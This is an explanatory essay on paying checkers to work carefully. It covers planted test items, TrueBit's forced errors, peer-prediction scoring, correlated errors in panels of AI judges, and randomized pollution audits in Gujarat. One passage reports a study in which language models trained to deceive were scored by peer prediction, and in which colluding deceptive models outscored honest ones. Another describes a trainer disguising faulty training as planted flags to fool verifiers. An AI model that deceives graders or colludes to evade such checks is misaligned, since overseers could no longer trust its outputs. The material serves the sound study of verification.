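If careful checking costs 5 per item and raises detection from zero to 80%, and the principal plants 2% of the items, the fine for each missed plant must be at least 5 / (0.02 × 0.8), or 312.5. Below that, the checker does better by skipping the work. With a fine of 312.5 and a batch of 1,000 that includes 20 plants, a checker that reads nothing pays 6,250 in fines. A careful checker misses four plants, pays 1,250 in fines and spends 5,000 on the work, for the same total of 6,250.

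Limited liability sets a minimum for the share of plants. If the checker can lose at most 100 for a missed plant, the principal must plant at least 6.25% of the items. A cap of 50 raises that minimum to 12.5%. More plants mean more preparation for the principal and more unproductive work for the checker. The principal could instead pay a bonus of 312.5 for each plant found, so that the checker never owes anything, but the checker could then collect all 20 bonuses by flagging every item.

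### Why some plants must be sound

Fines for missed plants have the same weakness, because a checker that flags everything never misses one. The principal therefore needs to plant sound items too. Suppose it plants 20 faulty and 20 sound items among the 1,000 and charges the same fine for every wrong verdict on them. A careful checker with the running example's error rates misses four of the faulty plants and flags two of the sound ones, for six wrong verdicts. Passing everything or flagging everything produces 20. Careful work avoids 14 fines and costs 5,000, so each fine must be at least about 357 for careful work to pay off.

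These fines also set the checker's threshold. With equal numbers of faulty and sound plants and equal fines for misses and false alarms, the checker does best to flag whenever the evidence points towards a fault at all. For real items, that means flagging when the probability of a fault is above the base rate of 10%. A principal that wants a threshold of 25% should fine a false alarm on a sound plant three times as much as a miss on a faulty one, because a faulty item is three times as likely as a sound one to produce evidence at that threshold.

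Crowdsourcing projects often punish a failed test by withholding pay. In an experiment reported in *Swift Linked Data Miner* (2017), each set of questions contained one test question, and workers who got it wrong lost their pay for the whole set. Some tests required a "yes" and others a "no", so nobody could pass them all by repeating one answer. If both kinds are equally common, a worker who reads nothing passes half the tests, while one with the error rates above passes 85%. The threat of losing the set's pay is then enough to motivate careful work if the pay is at least 5 / 0.35, or about 14.3 per question, however many questions are in the set. Nobody can lose more than the pay for the work, but careful workers lose their pay for 15% of their sets.

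When real faults are rare, repeat checks need larger fines than planted items do. Re-examining 20 random items finds only about two faulty ones, so the fine for each miss would have to be 3,125 instead of 312.5. But because the test items are real, the checker cannot recognise them by their appearance. Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat faced repeat checks of this kind, as "Auditing: who pays the auditor and what liability does" describes.

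### Secretly arranged violations

Planting items can also solve the verifier's dilemma, in which nobody breaks the rules, so the checker has no reason to look. Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, gives the example of Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to compare the till with the bills each night. If Ann paid a bonus for a particular report, Bob could make that report without counting, and flat pay would give him no reason to count. Ann therefore secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't.

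In the general version, a monitor watches a worker whom the principal sometimes secretly tells to shirk. The rarer the instruction, the more the monitor earns for reporting it correctly. If watching costs 5 and the principal asks for shirking 2% of the time, the monitor earns 250 for correctly reporting shirking and about 5.10 for correctly reporting work. A monitor who doesn't watch earns 5 on average, whichever report it makes. A monitor who watches earns 10 on average and keeps 5 after the cost of watching, so it is willing to watch. This is balanced pay, except that the principal chooses the base rate.

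The payment for catching a violation grows without limit as arranged violations become rarer. If payments were capped at 100, the principal would have to ask for shirking at least 5% of the time. Rahman relates this to Gary Becker's idea that large penalties can make up for infrequent monitoring. They can do so only as far as the cap on payments allows.

Arranged shirking also wastes some of the worker's output. Rahman suggests avoiding this loss by asking the worker to do something harmless that the monitor would notice, such as changing the colour of his socks.

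A more serious weakness is that the worker could tell the monitor about the secret instruction, and then neither would need to make any effort. Rahman shows how to adjust the payments so that the worker has no reason to volunteer the information, but with only one worker, no adjustment can stop the monitor from buying it.

### TrueBit's forced errors

TrueBit is a design for buying long computations from strangers through the Ethereum blockchain. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, offer verifiers a bounty for errors and, to make the bounty worth pursuing, ensure that there are some errors to find:

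1. A "solver" carries out the computation and prepares a correct answer and a wrong one. The solver publishes a hash of each, a short code that fixes the answer without revealing it.
2. A random draw decides whether the solver must submit the wrong answer. The draw combines a secret number, to which the solver has already committed, with one that Ethereum generates after the solver has fixed both answers. Only the solver can see the result.
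3. The solver submits the answer that the draw requires.
4. Verifiers decide whether to challenge it, without knowing the result of the draw.
5. If anyone challenges, the solver reveals the secret number. If the draw required an error, the challengers receive a jackpot and the solver supplies the correct answer. Otherwise, a dispute procedure decides who is right, and the loser forfeits a deposit.

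Forced errors occur about once in a thousand tasks. If checking costs 5, the jackpot must be at least 5,000 to cover that cost, even for a verifier who expects to be the only challenger. Two challengers would each get half the jackpot and three would each get a quarter, so nobody gains by posing as several people. The risk of losing a deposit discourages verifiers from challenging every answer.

The jackpots come from a fund, and no payout may exceed a third of it. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that customers would have to pay a tax of 5 to 50 times the cost of the computation to maintain the fund. They explain that verifiers may demand extra pay because their rewards are irregular.

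### Harmless plants in AI training

Zhao and colleagues' system for checking AI training uses harmless planted items, like the socks in Rahman's example. They call these items "flags", but not in the sense of a verdict.

Training is split into many stages, each with a random seed, a number that fixes the order in which the model sees its training data. The rules give every stage a normal seed and two alternatives that are equally valid for training. The trainer secretly flags some stages, 20% in the experiments, by training each with one of its alternative seeds. The trainer then commits to a record of these choices, and several verifiers repeat a random selection of stages. If the normal seed doesn't reproduce a stage, a verifier tries one of the alternatives and reports which kind of flag it found. The trainer and the verifiers reveal their records only after all of them have committed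 to an answer.

The system uses two kinds of flag because, with only one, a verifier could report a flag as soon as the normal seed failed. A verifier that guesses between two kinds is wrong half the time, and the penalty for a wrong report is twice the reward for correctly identifying a flag. Because verifiers also report the kind of flag, the system falls outside Zhao and colleagues' own impossibility theorem, which applies to verifiers that can report only "success" or "fail".

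If repeating a stage costs 5 and a fifth of the stages contain flags, their formula requires a reward of more than 55 for each flag. At that reward, a verifier that called every stage normal without looking would lose 110 on each flagged stage, an average of 22 per stage. TrueBit would need a jackpot of 5,000 for checks that cost the same. Harmless planted items are much easier to combine with limited liability because the principal can use so many of them.

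However, a dishonest trainer can exploit flags by committing to a record that describes a badly trained stage as a flag. A verifier that has ruled out the normal seed and one of the two alternatives will assume that the trainer used the other. In Zhao and colleagues' design, checking such a stage exposes it only half the time, so the verifiers have to sample more stages.

Harmless plants work well here because the verifier only has to repeat a stage. If a referee reported an odd symbol hidden in a manuscript's appendix, that could show that the referee had opened the appendix, but not that they had followed the proof.

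### When checkers recognise the plants

Airports provide some of the best evidence on how realistic planted items are. Many use threat image projection, software that inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray images of passengers' belongings. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report that screeners at a European airport detected 88% of these planted threats. Earlier studies found rates of about 80% to 90%.

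The researchers then had 51 screeners from the airport rate 600 of the images. Judging by the ratings, 34% of planted images were unrealistic, either because the object was in an odd position or because no terrorist would have put it there. For example, a gun might lie on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the images with the threat among loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with the threat in a bag.

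Unrealistic threats are probably easier to spot, so the hit rate probably overstates how well screeners would detect real ones. If screeners caught all of the 34% of planted threats that were unrealistic, an overall rate of 88% would mean they caught about 82% of the rest. The test still seems useful for comparing screeners, since those who do better on planted images also do better in a separate certification test. Planting threats only in bags would make them more realistic, but Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that screeners might then pay less attention to trays.

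Screeners at many airports must retrain if their hit rate falls below a minimum. The hit rate doesn't count false alarms, so on its own it would reward a screener for stopping every bag.

In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) compared obvious and disguised test questions in crowdsourced labelling. They asked 90 people to choose the better of two AI answers to each question. The obvious tests told people which option to select. The disguised tests looked like the rest of the task and had answers that an AI model trained on human preferences could predict with high confidence. People who answered all the disguised tests correctly were more accurate on the remaining questions than people who failed at least one. The difference was smaller for the obvious tests, presumably because some people noticed the instruction but put little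 thought into the remaining questions.

Adding test questions helps less when workers can adjust their effort in response. Liu and colleagues model a worker who earns a bonus for passing a test of n questions with known answers. If the worker's effort were fixed, the risk of failing a good worker by chance would fall exponentially as n grew. But when the test is more accurate, the worker can safely aim just above the pass mark. The principal's loss relative to controlling effort directly therefore shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). At that rate, going from 25 to 100 questions reduces the loss by a factor of about 2.4.

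*A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) warns that workers can collectively identify the test questions and save their attention for those. This is easiest when a principal gives everyone the same few tests, because workers can compare questions and see which ones recur. New planted items prevent this but take more work to prepare.

Planted faults make faults seem more common, even when the checker can't tell which ones are planted. Adding 20 faulty items to the 1,000 in the running example raises the base rate only from 10% to 11.8%. If only one of the 1,000 were faulty, the same 20 would raise it from 0.1% to about 2.1%, and the checker should flag on weaker evidence. Airports want this effect because it counteracts the tendency to miss rare threats. But with only one real fault among the 21, the checker would mostly learn what planted faults look like.

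### Who checks the second checker

Repeat checks seem to require an endless chain of checkers, because each person who repeats a check also needs a reason to do it carefully. Planted items avoid this problem because the principal already knows the answer. Rahman's argument also covers shortcuts that no test would reveal. Such a shortcut never changes the monitor's reports, whatever the workers do, so it detects violations as well as proper monitoring and does no harm. If a shortcut does change the report in some situation, the principal can arrange that situation and punish the wrong report.

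The principal must still be honest about which items it planted. A principal that saves money when the checker fails could lie about the answers after seeing the verdicts. TrueBit prevents this by making the solver commit to both answers beforehand. An employer could leave a sealed list of the planted items with a third party.

When a checker flags an item, the principal can often avoid repeating the whole check, because the checker can point to the fault. In a TrueBit dispute, the solver and the challenger narrow their disagreement over several rounds to one small step, which Ethereum's computers then repeat. If each round halved the disputed part, 20 rounds would reduce a million steps to one. Nobody can confirm a pass this way, because a correct answer requires every step to be right.

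Suppose confirming or rejecting a reported fault costs 1 and a full check costs 5. In the running example, the principal could investigate all 170 flags for 170 and identify the 90 false alarms. Re-examining the 830 passed items would cost 4,150 and find at most 20 misses. The principal would do better to investigate every flag and use planted faults to test for misses. It would not need to plant sound items, because investigating the flags would catch the false alarms.

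How much work this saves depends on how specific the flag is. An editor can quickly confirm a referee's report of a division by zero, but if the referee only calls an argument unconvincing, the editor still has most of the work to do. False reports can also take a long time to reject, as curl's security team found. One response is to train another checker to check the flags, as the AI company DeepSeek did with its "meta-verifier", described in "AI models trained as checkers".

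## Scoring verdicts when the truth is not available

Planted items and repeat checks require somebody who knows, or can find out, whether an item is faulty. When nobody can, or when finding out costs too much, the principal can give the same item to two checkers and pay each according to how its verdict relates to the other's. Economists call this peer prediction.

### Paying for agreement

The simplest version pays both checkers whenever they agree. Suppose two honest checkers examine the 1,000 items of the running example, each with the earlier yes/no signal (80% hits, 10% false alarms). If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of the faulty items and 82% of the sound ones, or 80.6% of all items. Two checkers who pass every item without reading it agree 100% of the time and avoid the work of checking.

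When checkers are rewarded for agreeing, a checker does better by passing everything than by checking honestly, even if the other checker is honest. An honest checker passes 83% of items, so a partner who passes everything agrees with it 83% of the time, whereas two honest checkers agree 80.6% of the time. Even a checker that has done the work and found signs of a fault does better by passing the item, because the other checker will flag it only 43% of the time.

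Kleros, a service on the Ethereum blockchain that has reportedly settled more than a thousand disputes, rewards jurors for voting with the majority. *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* (Caragiannis and Schwartzbach, 2023) models jurors who care only about being paid. A juror who makes no effort is right half the time. Effort makes well-informed jurors more accurate and misinformed jurors less accurate, but nobody knows which kind a given juror is. Jurors can only compare their own opinions on past cases with the majority's verdicts.

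Whatever the payments, one equilibrium is for no juror to make any effort. Every equilibrium that usually produces the right verdict also has a mirror image in which every juror reverses their vote, so the verdict is wrong as often as the original is right. If past majorities were usually wrong, a well-informed juror learns that they earn more by voting against their own judgement.

Caragiannis and Schwartzbach then ran 50-round simulations with 100 jurors who started with enough effort for a well-informed juror to be right 82% of the time. When the reward for siding with the majority was less than about 2.5 times the cost of that effort, the verdicts were mostly random. Larger rewards made the verdicts usually right if enough jurors were well informed, but usually wrong if too few were. When jurors started with very little effort, the verdicts stayed mostly random even if the reward was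 otherwise large enough.

### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

Checkers who judge many items give the principal more to work with. In 2013 Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a correction that Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, simplify and extend. It works as follows:

1. Two checkers each examine several items, including at least one that both examine.
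2. The principal secretly picks a shared item and pays each checker 1 if their verdicts on it agree.
3. The principal then picks two other items, one from each checker's list, and subtracts 1 if the first checker's verdict on one matches the second checker's verdict on the other.

Verdicts on different items can match only by chance or habit. Honest checkers in the example each flag 17% of items, so their verdicts on different items match 71.8% of the time (0.17² + 0.83²). Their average score is 0.088 (0.806 − 0.718). Two checkers who pass everything match on every pair of items, so they score 0 (1 − 1). A checker who flags a random selection also averages 0.

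For independent errors, the average score is

2 × π × (1 − π) × s₁ × s₂,

where π is the base rate and s is a checker's hit rate minus its false-alarm rate, which is 0.7 for both checkers here. If one checker doesn't look, its s is zero, and the other earns nothing by looking. An equilibrium without effort therefore still exists, but it no longer pays better than honest work.

The correction also determines the threshold. Flagging an item raises a checker's expected score if the other checker is more likely to flag that item than to flag an average item, which happens when the item's probability of a fault exceeds the base rate. The checker therefore uses the base rate, 10%, as its threshold, just as it would under balanced pay, even if the principal would prefer a different threshold.

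If looking costs $7, each point must be worth about $79. The average payment is then $7 per item, but a checker can owe $79 when its score is −1. If limited liability rules that out, the principal can rescale the scores to lie between 0 and 1, which halves the gain from looking to 0.044. Balanced pay gives a gain of 0.07 under the same limits, but it requires knowing the truth.

The proof assumes that checkers care only about their average pay, that the items look alike beforehand, that checkers can't tell which items are shared, and that the checkers' evidence is positively correlated. A restaurant reviewer who wants to help a friend's business violates the first assumption.

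### More than two verdicts

The correction can fail when checkers give grades instead of flagging or passing. If one marker gives an essay 1 out of 5, another is more likely than usual to give it 1 or 2. Both markers can then raise their own scores by reporting 1 whenever they think the essay deserves a 1 or a 2.

Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 peer assessments of answers to 104 questions in online courses. The condition that rules out this kind of merging held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more. Their alternative, the Correlated Agreement mechanism, counts two grades as matching if they occur together more often than they would by chance. Honest reporting then scores at least as high as any other joint strategy, and higher than any that ignores the work. The mechanism may not distinguish between two grades that are correlated with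 the same set of other grades, so a marker who confuses them may score just as well.

Another family of rules pays a checker according to the mutual information between two checkers' reports, a measure of how much one report reveals about the other. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) seeks rules of this kind under which honest reporting maximises a checker's expected pay whatever the other checker does. A checker who always gives the same verdict earns nothing, because that verdict reveals nothing about the other checker's reports.

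### Cheap signals, shared errors and collusion

All these rules reward checkers for basing their verdicts on something they share, even if it isn't knowledge of the faults. Shnayder and colleagues point out that students marking essays could base their grades on length, and people labelling images could use the colour of the top-left pixel. The table shows what checkers would earn by using such shortcuts in the running example.

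| What both checkers do | Agreement on the same item | Agreement on different items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check honestly, with independent errors | 80.6% | 71.8% | 0.088 |
| Check honestly, with identical errors | 100% | 71.8% | 0.28 |
| Flag the longer half of the items | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Pass everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Flagging by length pays more than five times as much as honest checking and takes almost no work. Flagging by any other visible feature would also pay better than honest checking if both checkers used it and it appeared in between 5% and 95% of the items. They might not have to discuss it, since both could independently choose the same obvious feature.

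Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, therefore prefer a simpler scheme if a trusted evaluator can judge a few items. With some probability, the scheme compares a checker's report with the evaluator's judgement; otherwise it pays the checker unconditionally. They show that this gives stronger incentives than a large set of peer-prediction mechanisms while using the evaluator less. In the running example, applying balanced pay to a random 10% of items would reduce the gain from looking to 0.007 per item, so the payments would have to be ten times as large to compensate. But checkers who agreed to flag long items would earn nothing extra by doing so.

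*Incentive-Compatible Recovery from Manipulated Signals, with Applications to Decentralized Physical Infrastructure* (Milionis, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2025) studies observers who report on someone who can manipulate what they see. For example, they may estimate a computer's location from how quickly it replies. The computer can delay its replies to seem farther away, but it can't seem nearer, so a payment rule can elicit its true location only if the observers surround it. The paper's mechanism has an honest equilibrium, which becomes the only equilibrium if there is any chance that one observer is honest regardless of pay. The principal could run such an observer itself.

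They also show that, in general, no mechanism in their setting can resist collusion. If the computer's owner secretly controls some of the observers, the principal needs another safeguard, such as restricting who can take part.

### Capture-the-flag peer prediction

The corrected score also shrinks as faults become rarer. Honest checking scores only 0.0097 at a base rate of 1%, and zero if nobody cheats, which is the verifier's dilemma again. *It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) addresses this by combining agreement payments with planted items. Its "flags" are harmless plants like those in the AI-training system described in the last section. The scheme requires knowing how common the plants are, but not which items they are.

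In their worked example, a quarter of the training stages contain plant A, a quarter contain plant B, and nobody cheats. Two verifiers each repeat a random half of the stages and report the rest as normal. A verifier that finds plant A therefore knows that the other verifier has a 50% chance of finding it too and no chance of finding plant B in that stage.

A table sets each verifier's payment for every combination of the two reports. Zhao and colleagues used linear programming to make the largest payment or fine as small as possible, while requiring honest reports to earn an expected profit of at least 0.2 and every alternative to lose at least 0.2. The resulting largest payment or fine was 7.4. All amounts are multiples of the cost of repeating a stage. The expected profits, after subtracting the cost of checking, are as follows.

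| What the verifier saw | Reports normal | Reports plant A | Reports plant B | Reports cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | +0.22 | −1.45 | −1.45 | −1.20 |
| Plant A | −4.53 | +0.47 | −5.00 | −0.20 |
| Cheating | −3.01 | −2.83 | −2.83 | +0.20 |
| Did not look | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.20 |

The results for plant B mirror those for plant A. Only honest checking earns a profit, provided the other verifier is honest. An honest verifier that expects no cheating still earns more than its costs, which avoids the dilemma. The same payments work until about 4.5% of the stages are dishonest. With more than two verifiers, each receives the average of its scores against all the others.

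The guarantee against malicious verifiers is much weaker. By Zhao and colleagues' general formula, it holds for these payments only if at most about 1.4% of the other verifiers are malicious. Requiring a profit margin wider than 0.2 would raise that limit but also increase the payments and fines. Their model also assumes that honest work never looks like cheating, which rules out many of the false alarms that real checkers would raise.

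Verifiers who share what they see can still gain by colluding. One can do the work while the rest copy its report, or they can all give the same report after seeing different things. Zhao and colleagues consider this fairly harmless because at least one verifier has done the work. But a principal who wanted several independent opinions would be paying for copies of one report.

### Tests on language models

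Companies often use one language model to grade another's answers, an arrangement called LLM-as-a-judge. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, replaced the judge's grade with a peer-prediction score. Several models answer a question, and a separate "expert" model estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after seeing another's. The score is

log(probability after) − log(probability before).

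An answer earns a high score if it helps the expert predict what other models will say. The expert can be much weaker than the models it scores. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert can't solve the question alone, so it relies more on the answers it sees, and a misleading answer harms its predictions more.

The researchers tested peer prediction on 37,079 questions, including mathematics, science and law. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert model had only 135 million parameters. Retraining on the grades of a judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well. When the researchers tried to identify deceptive models, judges did worse than random guessing against models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction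 still worked with a size difference of more than 100 times.

The results varied a lot between pairings of models and between subjects. In one set of tests, Qiu and colleagues compared honest and deceptive copies of the same model, and the honest copy scored higher on between 44% and 81% of questions, depending on the expert and the model. Some of the best results came from experts larger than the models they scored. The correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 across mathematics topics, 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge.

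A large judge was also better than peer prediction at recognising correct answers from models of its own size or smaller. The 7-billion-parameter judge's grades had a correlation of 0.24 with correctness. The best correlation for peer prediction was 0.19, with an expert much smaller than the judge, and it was −0.16 with an expert as large as the judge.

Collusion remains a problem here. In one test with four models, the deceptive ones scored higher than the honest ones once they made up at least half the group. A smaller expert resisted collusion better, but Qiu and colleagues have no guarantee against it, since their theorems cover only a model that deceives alone.

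### How many opinions a panel of models provides

A common alternative is to ask several models and accept the majority verdict. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If the average correlation between the errors of n judges is ρ, the effective number of independent judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The formula is based on how much random variation remains in the judges' average error rate. The effective number of judges cannot exceed 1/ρ, however large the panel is.

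Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. The first five were worth nearly 2.0, and no number of similar judges could have been worth more than 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two similar tests, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

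All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. Unanimous verdicts were right only 91% of the time. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the truth and chose to include items on which people disagreed. But differences in difficulty, as measured by that disagreement, explained only 7% of the shortfall from the prediction under independence.

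Better models don't necessarily make more independent mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared several panels of models that chose the better answer in each of the same 400 pairs.

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective judges | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
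| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models came from different companies, yet they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Adding weaker judges to form a mixed panel raised the effective number of judges, but the mixed panel's majority verdict was less accurate than that of the three leading models. On a second dataset, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% accuracy against their 68.0%. A higher effective number means that the judges duplicate one another less, but it does not guarantee a more accurate verdict.

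In the running example, one checker misses 20 of the 100 faulty items. Two such checkers would both miss 4 of them if their errors were independent, but about 13 if their errors on each kind of item had a correlation of 0.56. That correlation would also raise their corrected agreement score from 0.088 to about 0.20, so the principal would pay them more than twice as much for less useful evidence.

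Changing the voting rule does little to solve this. Kohli tried weighting judges by accuracy and estimating each judge's error rates, but these methods closed at most 11% of the gap to the independent prediction, even with access to the correct answers. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of items with trusted answers to measure the judges' accuracy, find their shared mistakes and choose a voting rule. On eight fact-checking datasets, their own selection method chose an ordinary majority vote every time.

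## Auditing: who pays the auditor and what liability does

A company that needs an audit usually chooses the auditor and pays the fee, even though investors, lenders or a regulator rely on the result. So the company under examination, rather than the principal, controls the auditor's pay, and it can hire a different auditor the next year.

This makes flagging more expensive. Suppose an auditor that flags a client loses future fees worth L, whether or not the fault is real. With a penalty of F for a false alarm and M for a miss, the auditor expects to lose (1 − p)F + L by flagging and pM by passing, so it flags when

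p > (F + L) / (F + M).

If a miss costs 9 and a false alarm costs 1, an auditor with no client to lose has a threshold of 10%, and the checker in the running example misses 14 of the 100 faults. If losing the client costs 4, the threshold rises to 50% and the checker misses 49. If losing the client costs 9 or more, the auditor never flags anything.

The fear of losing clients also weakens an auditor's incentive to examine items. With the yes/no signal used earlier, an item that shows signs of a fault has only a 47% chance of being faulty. An auditor with a threshold of 50% would therefore pass the item whatever the examination shows, so it may as well save the cost of examining it. An auditor that skips the work can charge less, and clients who want a clean report have no reason to object.

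### The audit market in Gujarat

Since 1996, the most polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit, for which an auditor visits three times and measures the plant's emissions. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied plants that hired private audit firms for this work.

Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator could decertify an auditor for filing false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

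Working with the regulator, the researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly chose 233 for a new system, which ran in 2009 and 2010. The other 240 continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
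3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
4. In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the repeat readings.

### How the accuracy pay worked

The formula started with the auditor's error on each pollutant:

δ = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) / standard deviation of repeat readings.

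The researchers averaged these errors over six measures of water pollution and, separately, over three air pollutants. The auditor's score was the average of the two results:

Δ = (Δ for water + Δ for air) / 2.

A score of 0 means the auditor's readings matched the repeat readings on average, and a score of −1 means they were one standard deviation too low. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed at 45,000.

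The formula may not have penalised overstatement and understatement equally, because the errors keep their signs and Duflo and colleagues don't specify whether they ranked auditors by distance from zero. They probably did, since they describe the groups as more and less accurate and an exact match scores zero. In that case, auditors scoring +0.5 and −0.5 earned the same. If they had ranked higher scores above lower ones, auditors could have earned more by exaggerating pollution.

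Under either ranking, opposite errors cancel out. An auditor that overstated one water pollutant by one standard deviation and understated another by the same amount would get the same score as one that measured both correctly. Averaging the absolute value of each error would have prevented this.

The formula also did little to discourage misses near the legal limit. One water measure, biochemical oxygen demand, reflects the amount of organic waste. For plants that discharged wastewater without further treatment, the limit was 30 milligrams per litre and the standard deviation was 203. Suppose a plant discharged 60, twice the limit, and its auditor reported 29. The error would be only 0.15 standard deviations, and because this measure made up a twelfth of the score, it would change the score by about 0.013.

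The bonus alone was also too small to cover the cost of the work. The best-paid auditors earned 17,500 rupees more per audit than the worst-paid, but the researchers estimate that taking the measurements properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs. An auditor that cared only about that year's profit would have earned more by inventing the readings and accepting the lowest rate. Auditors that took the measurements must have had other reasons, such as fear of losing their place in the scheme or their licence.

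### Fewer misses and less pollution

Late in the second year, the colleges repeated readings at plants under both systems. The table gives the share of readings within the legal limit, calculated from the researchers' estimates.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to repeat readings | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| According to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

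Under the old system, about 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new system reduced this by about 80%. Under the old system, auditors missed at least 65% of the readings that were really above the limit, compared with at least 14% under the new one. The true miss rates could be higher, because any false alarms would have offset some of the misses in these totals. Some disagreement between readings is natural because a plant's emissions vary from day to day.

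The false readings clustered just below the limit. Under the old system, 73% of auditors' readings for particulates, a form of air pollution, were between 75% and 100% of the limit. Of the repeat readings, only 19% were in that range and 59% were above the limit. Auditors apparently chose numbers low enough to pass and high enough to look believable. Under the new system, the share of auditors' readings just below the limit fell to 39%, still well above the 14% in the repeat readings.

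Auditors' readings averaged 0.30 standard deviations below the repeat readings under the old system and about 0.09 below under the new one, so on the whole auditors did not start to exaggerate pollution. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants under the new system. The improvement therefore did not come only from better firms joining the scheme.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

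The plants furthest above the limit reduced their pollution most, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties help explain this. When its own inspectors found pollution up to 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in less than 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. Honest audits therefore gave a moderately dirty plant little reason to clean up.

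The researchers estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth about $7,300. They are unsure of both figures, especially the value of cleaner air and water.

### Which parts of the new system mattered

The experiment's main limitation is that each plant got either the whole package or none of it, so the effects of the parts can't be separated. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat checks, an auditor could keep a higher fee without taking the measurements. Without random assignment, it could still win business by being lenient. And random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of an honest audit.

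Accuracy pay began only in the second year, so the researchers have some separate evidence on its effect. The pollution that auditors reported under the new system fell during the first year, as plants became cleaner. It then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, relative to the other plants and to the earlier trend. The researchers infer that accuracy pay improved reporting beyond what the system's other parts had achieved.

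This is weaker evidence than the experiment itself, because other things changed at the same time. The researchers explained the formula by showing auditors how it scored their first-year readings, so auditors also learned how accurate they had been, and they received new random assignments. The jump is in reported pollution, which would rise if auditors became more honest or if they began to exaggerate.

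In January 2015, Gujarat's regulator reformed its audits in response to the study. According to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the research, the new guidelines require random assignment of auditors and repeat checks. 3ie does not mention central payment or pay for accuracy in its summary. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the effects could fade if the people repeating the readings began to collude with auditors.

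### Warnings before bankruptcy

Financial auditors also have to warn investors if they have substantial doubt that a company can stay in business, usually over the following year. This warning is called a going-concern opinion. Researchers count a warning about a company that survives as a false alarm, or "Type I error", and a bankruptcy without a prior warning as a miss, or "Type II error".

A false alarm in this sense can still reflect good judgement. A company with a 30% chance of failing will usually survive, but investors may still want to know about the danger. The warning can also affect whether the company fails. A bank that reads it may refuse a loan and push the company into bankruptcy, which turns what would have been a false alarm into a hit. Or the owners may put in more money and save the company, in which case the auditor's justified warning counts as a false alarm.

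Dependence on the client has a slightly different effect here than in Gujarat. A polluting plant needs another audit next year even if this year's bad report was accurate, but a bankrupt company has little future business to take away. The lost fees, L, therefore matter mainly when the company survives, so they act as an extra penalty for false alarms. The threshold becomes

(F + L) / (F + L + M).

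With the earlier penalties of 1 and 9 and a client worth 4, this is about 36%. That is lower than the 50% in the first example but still far above the 10% that the penalties alone would produce.

### What liability predicts

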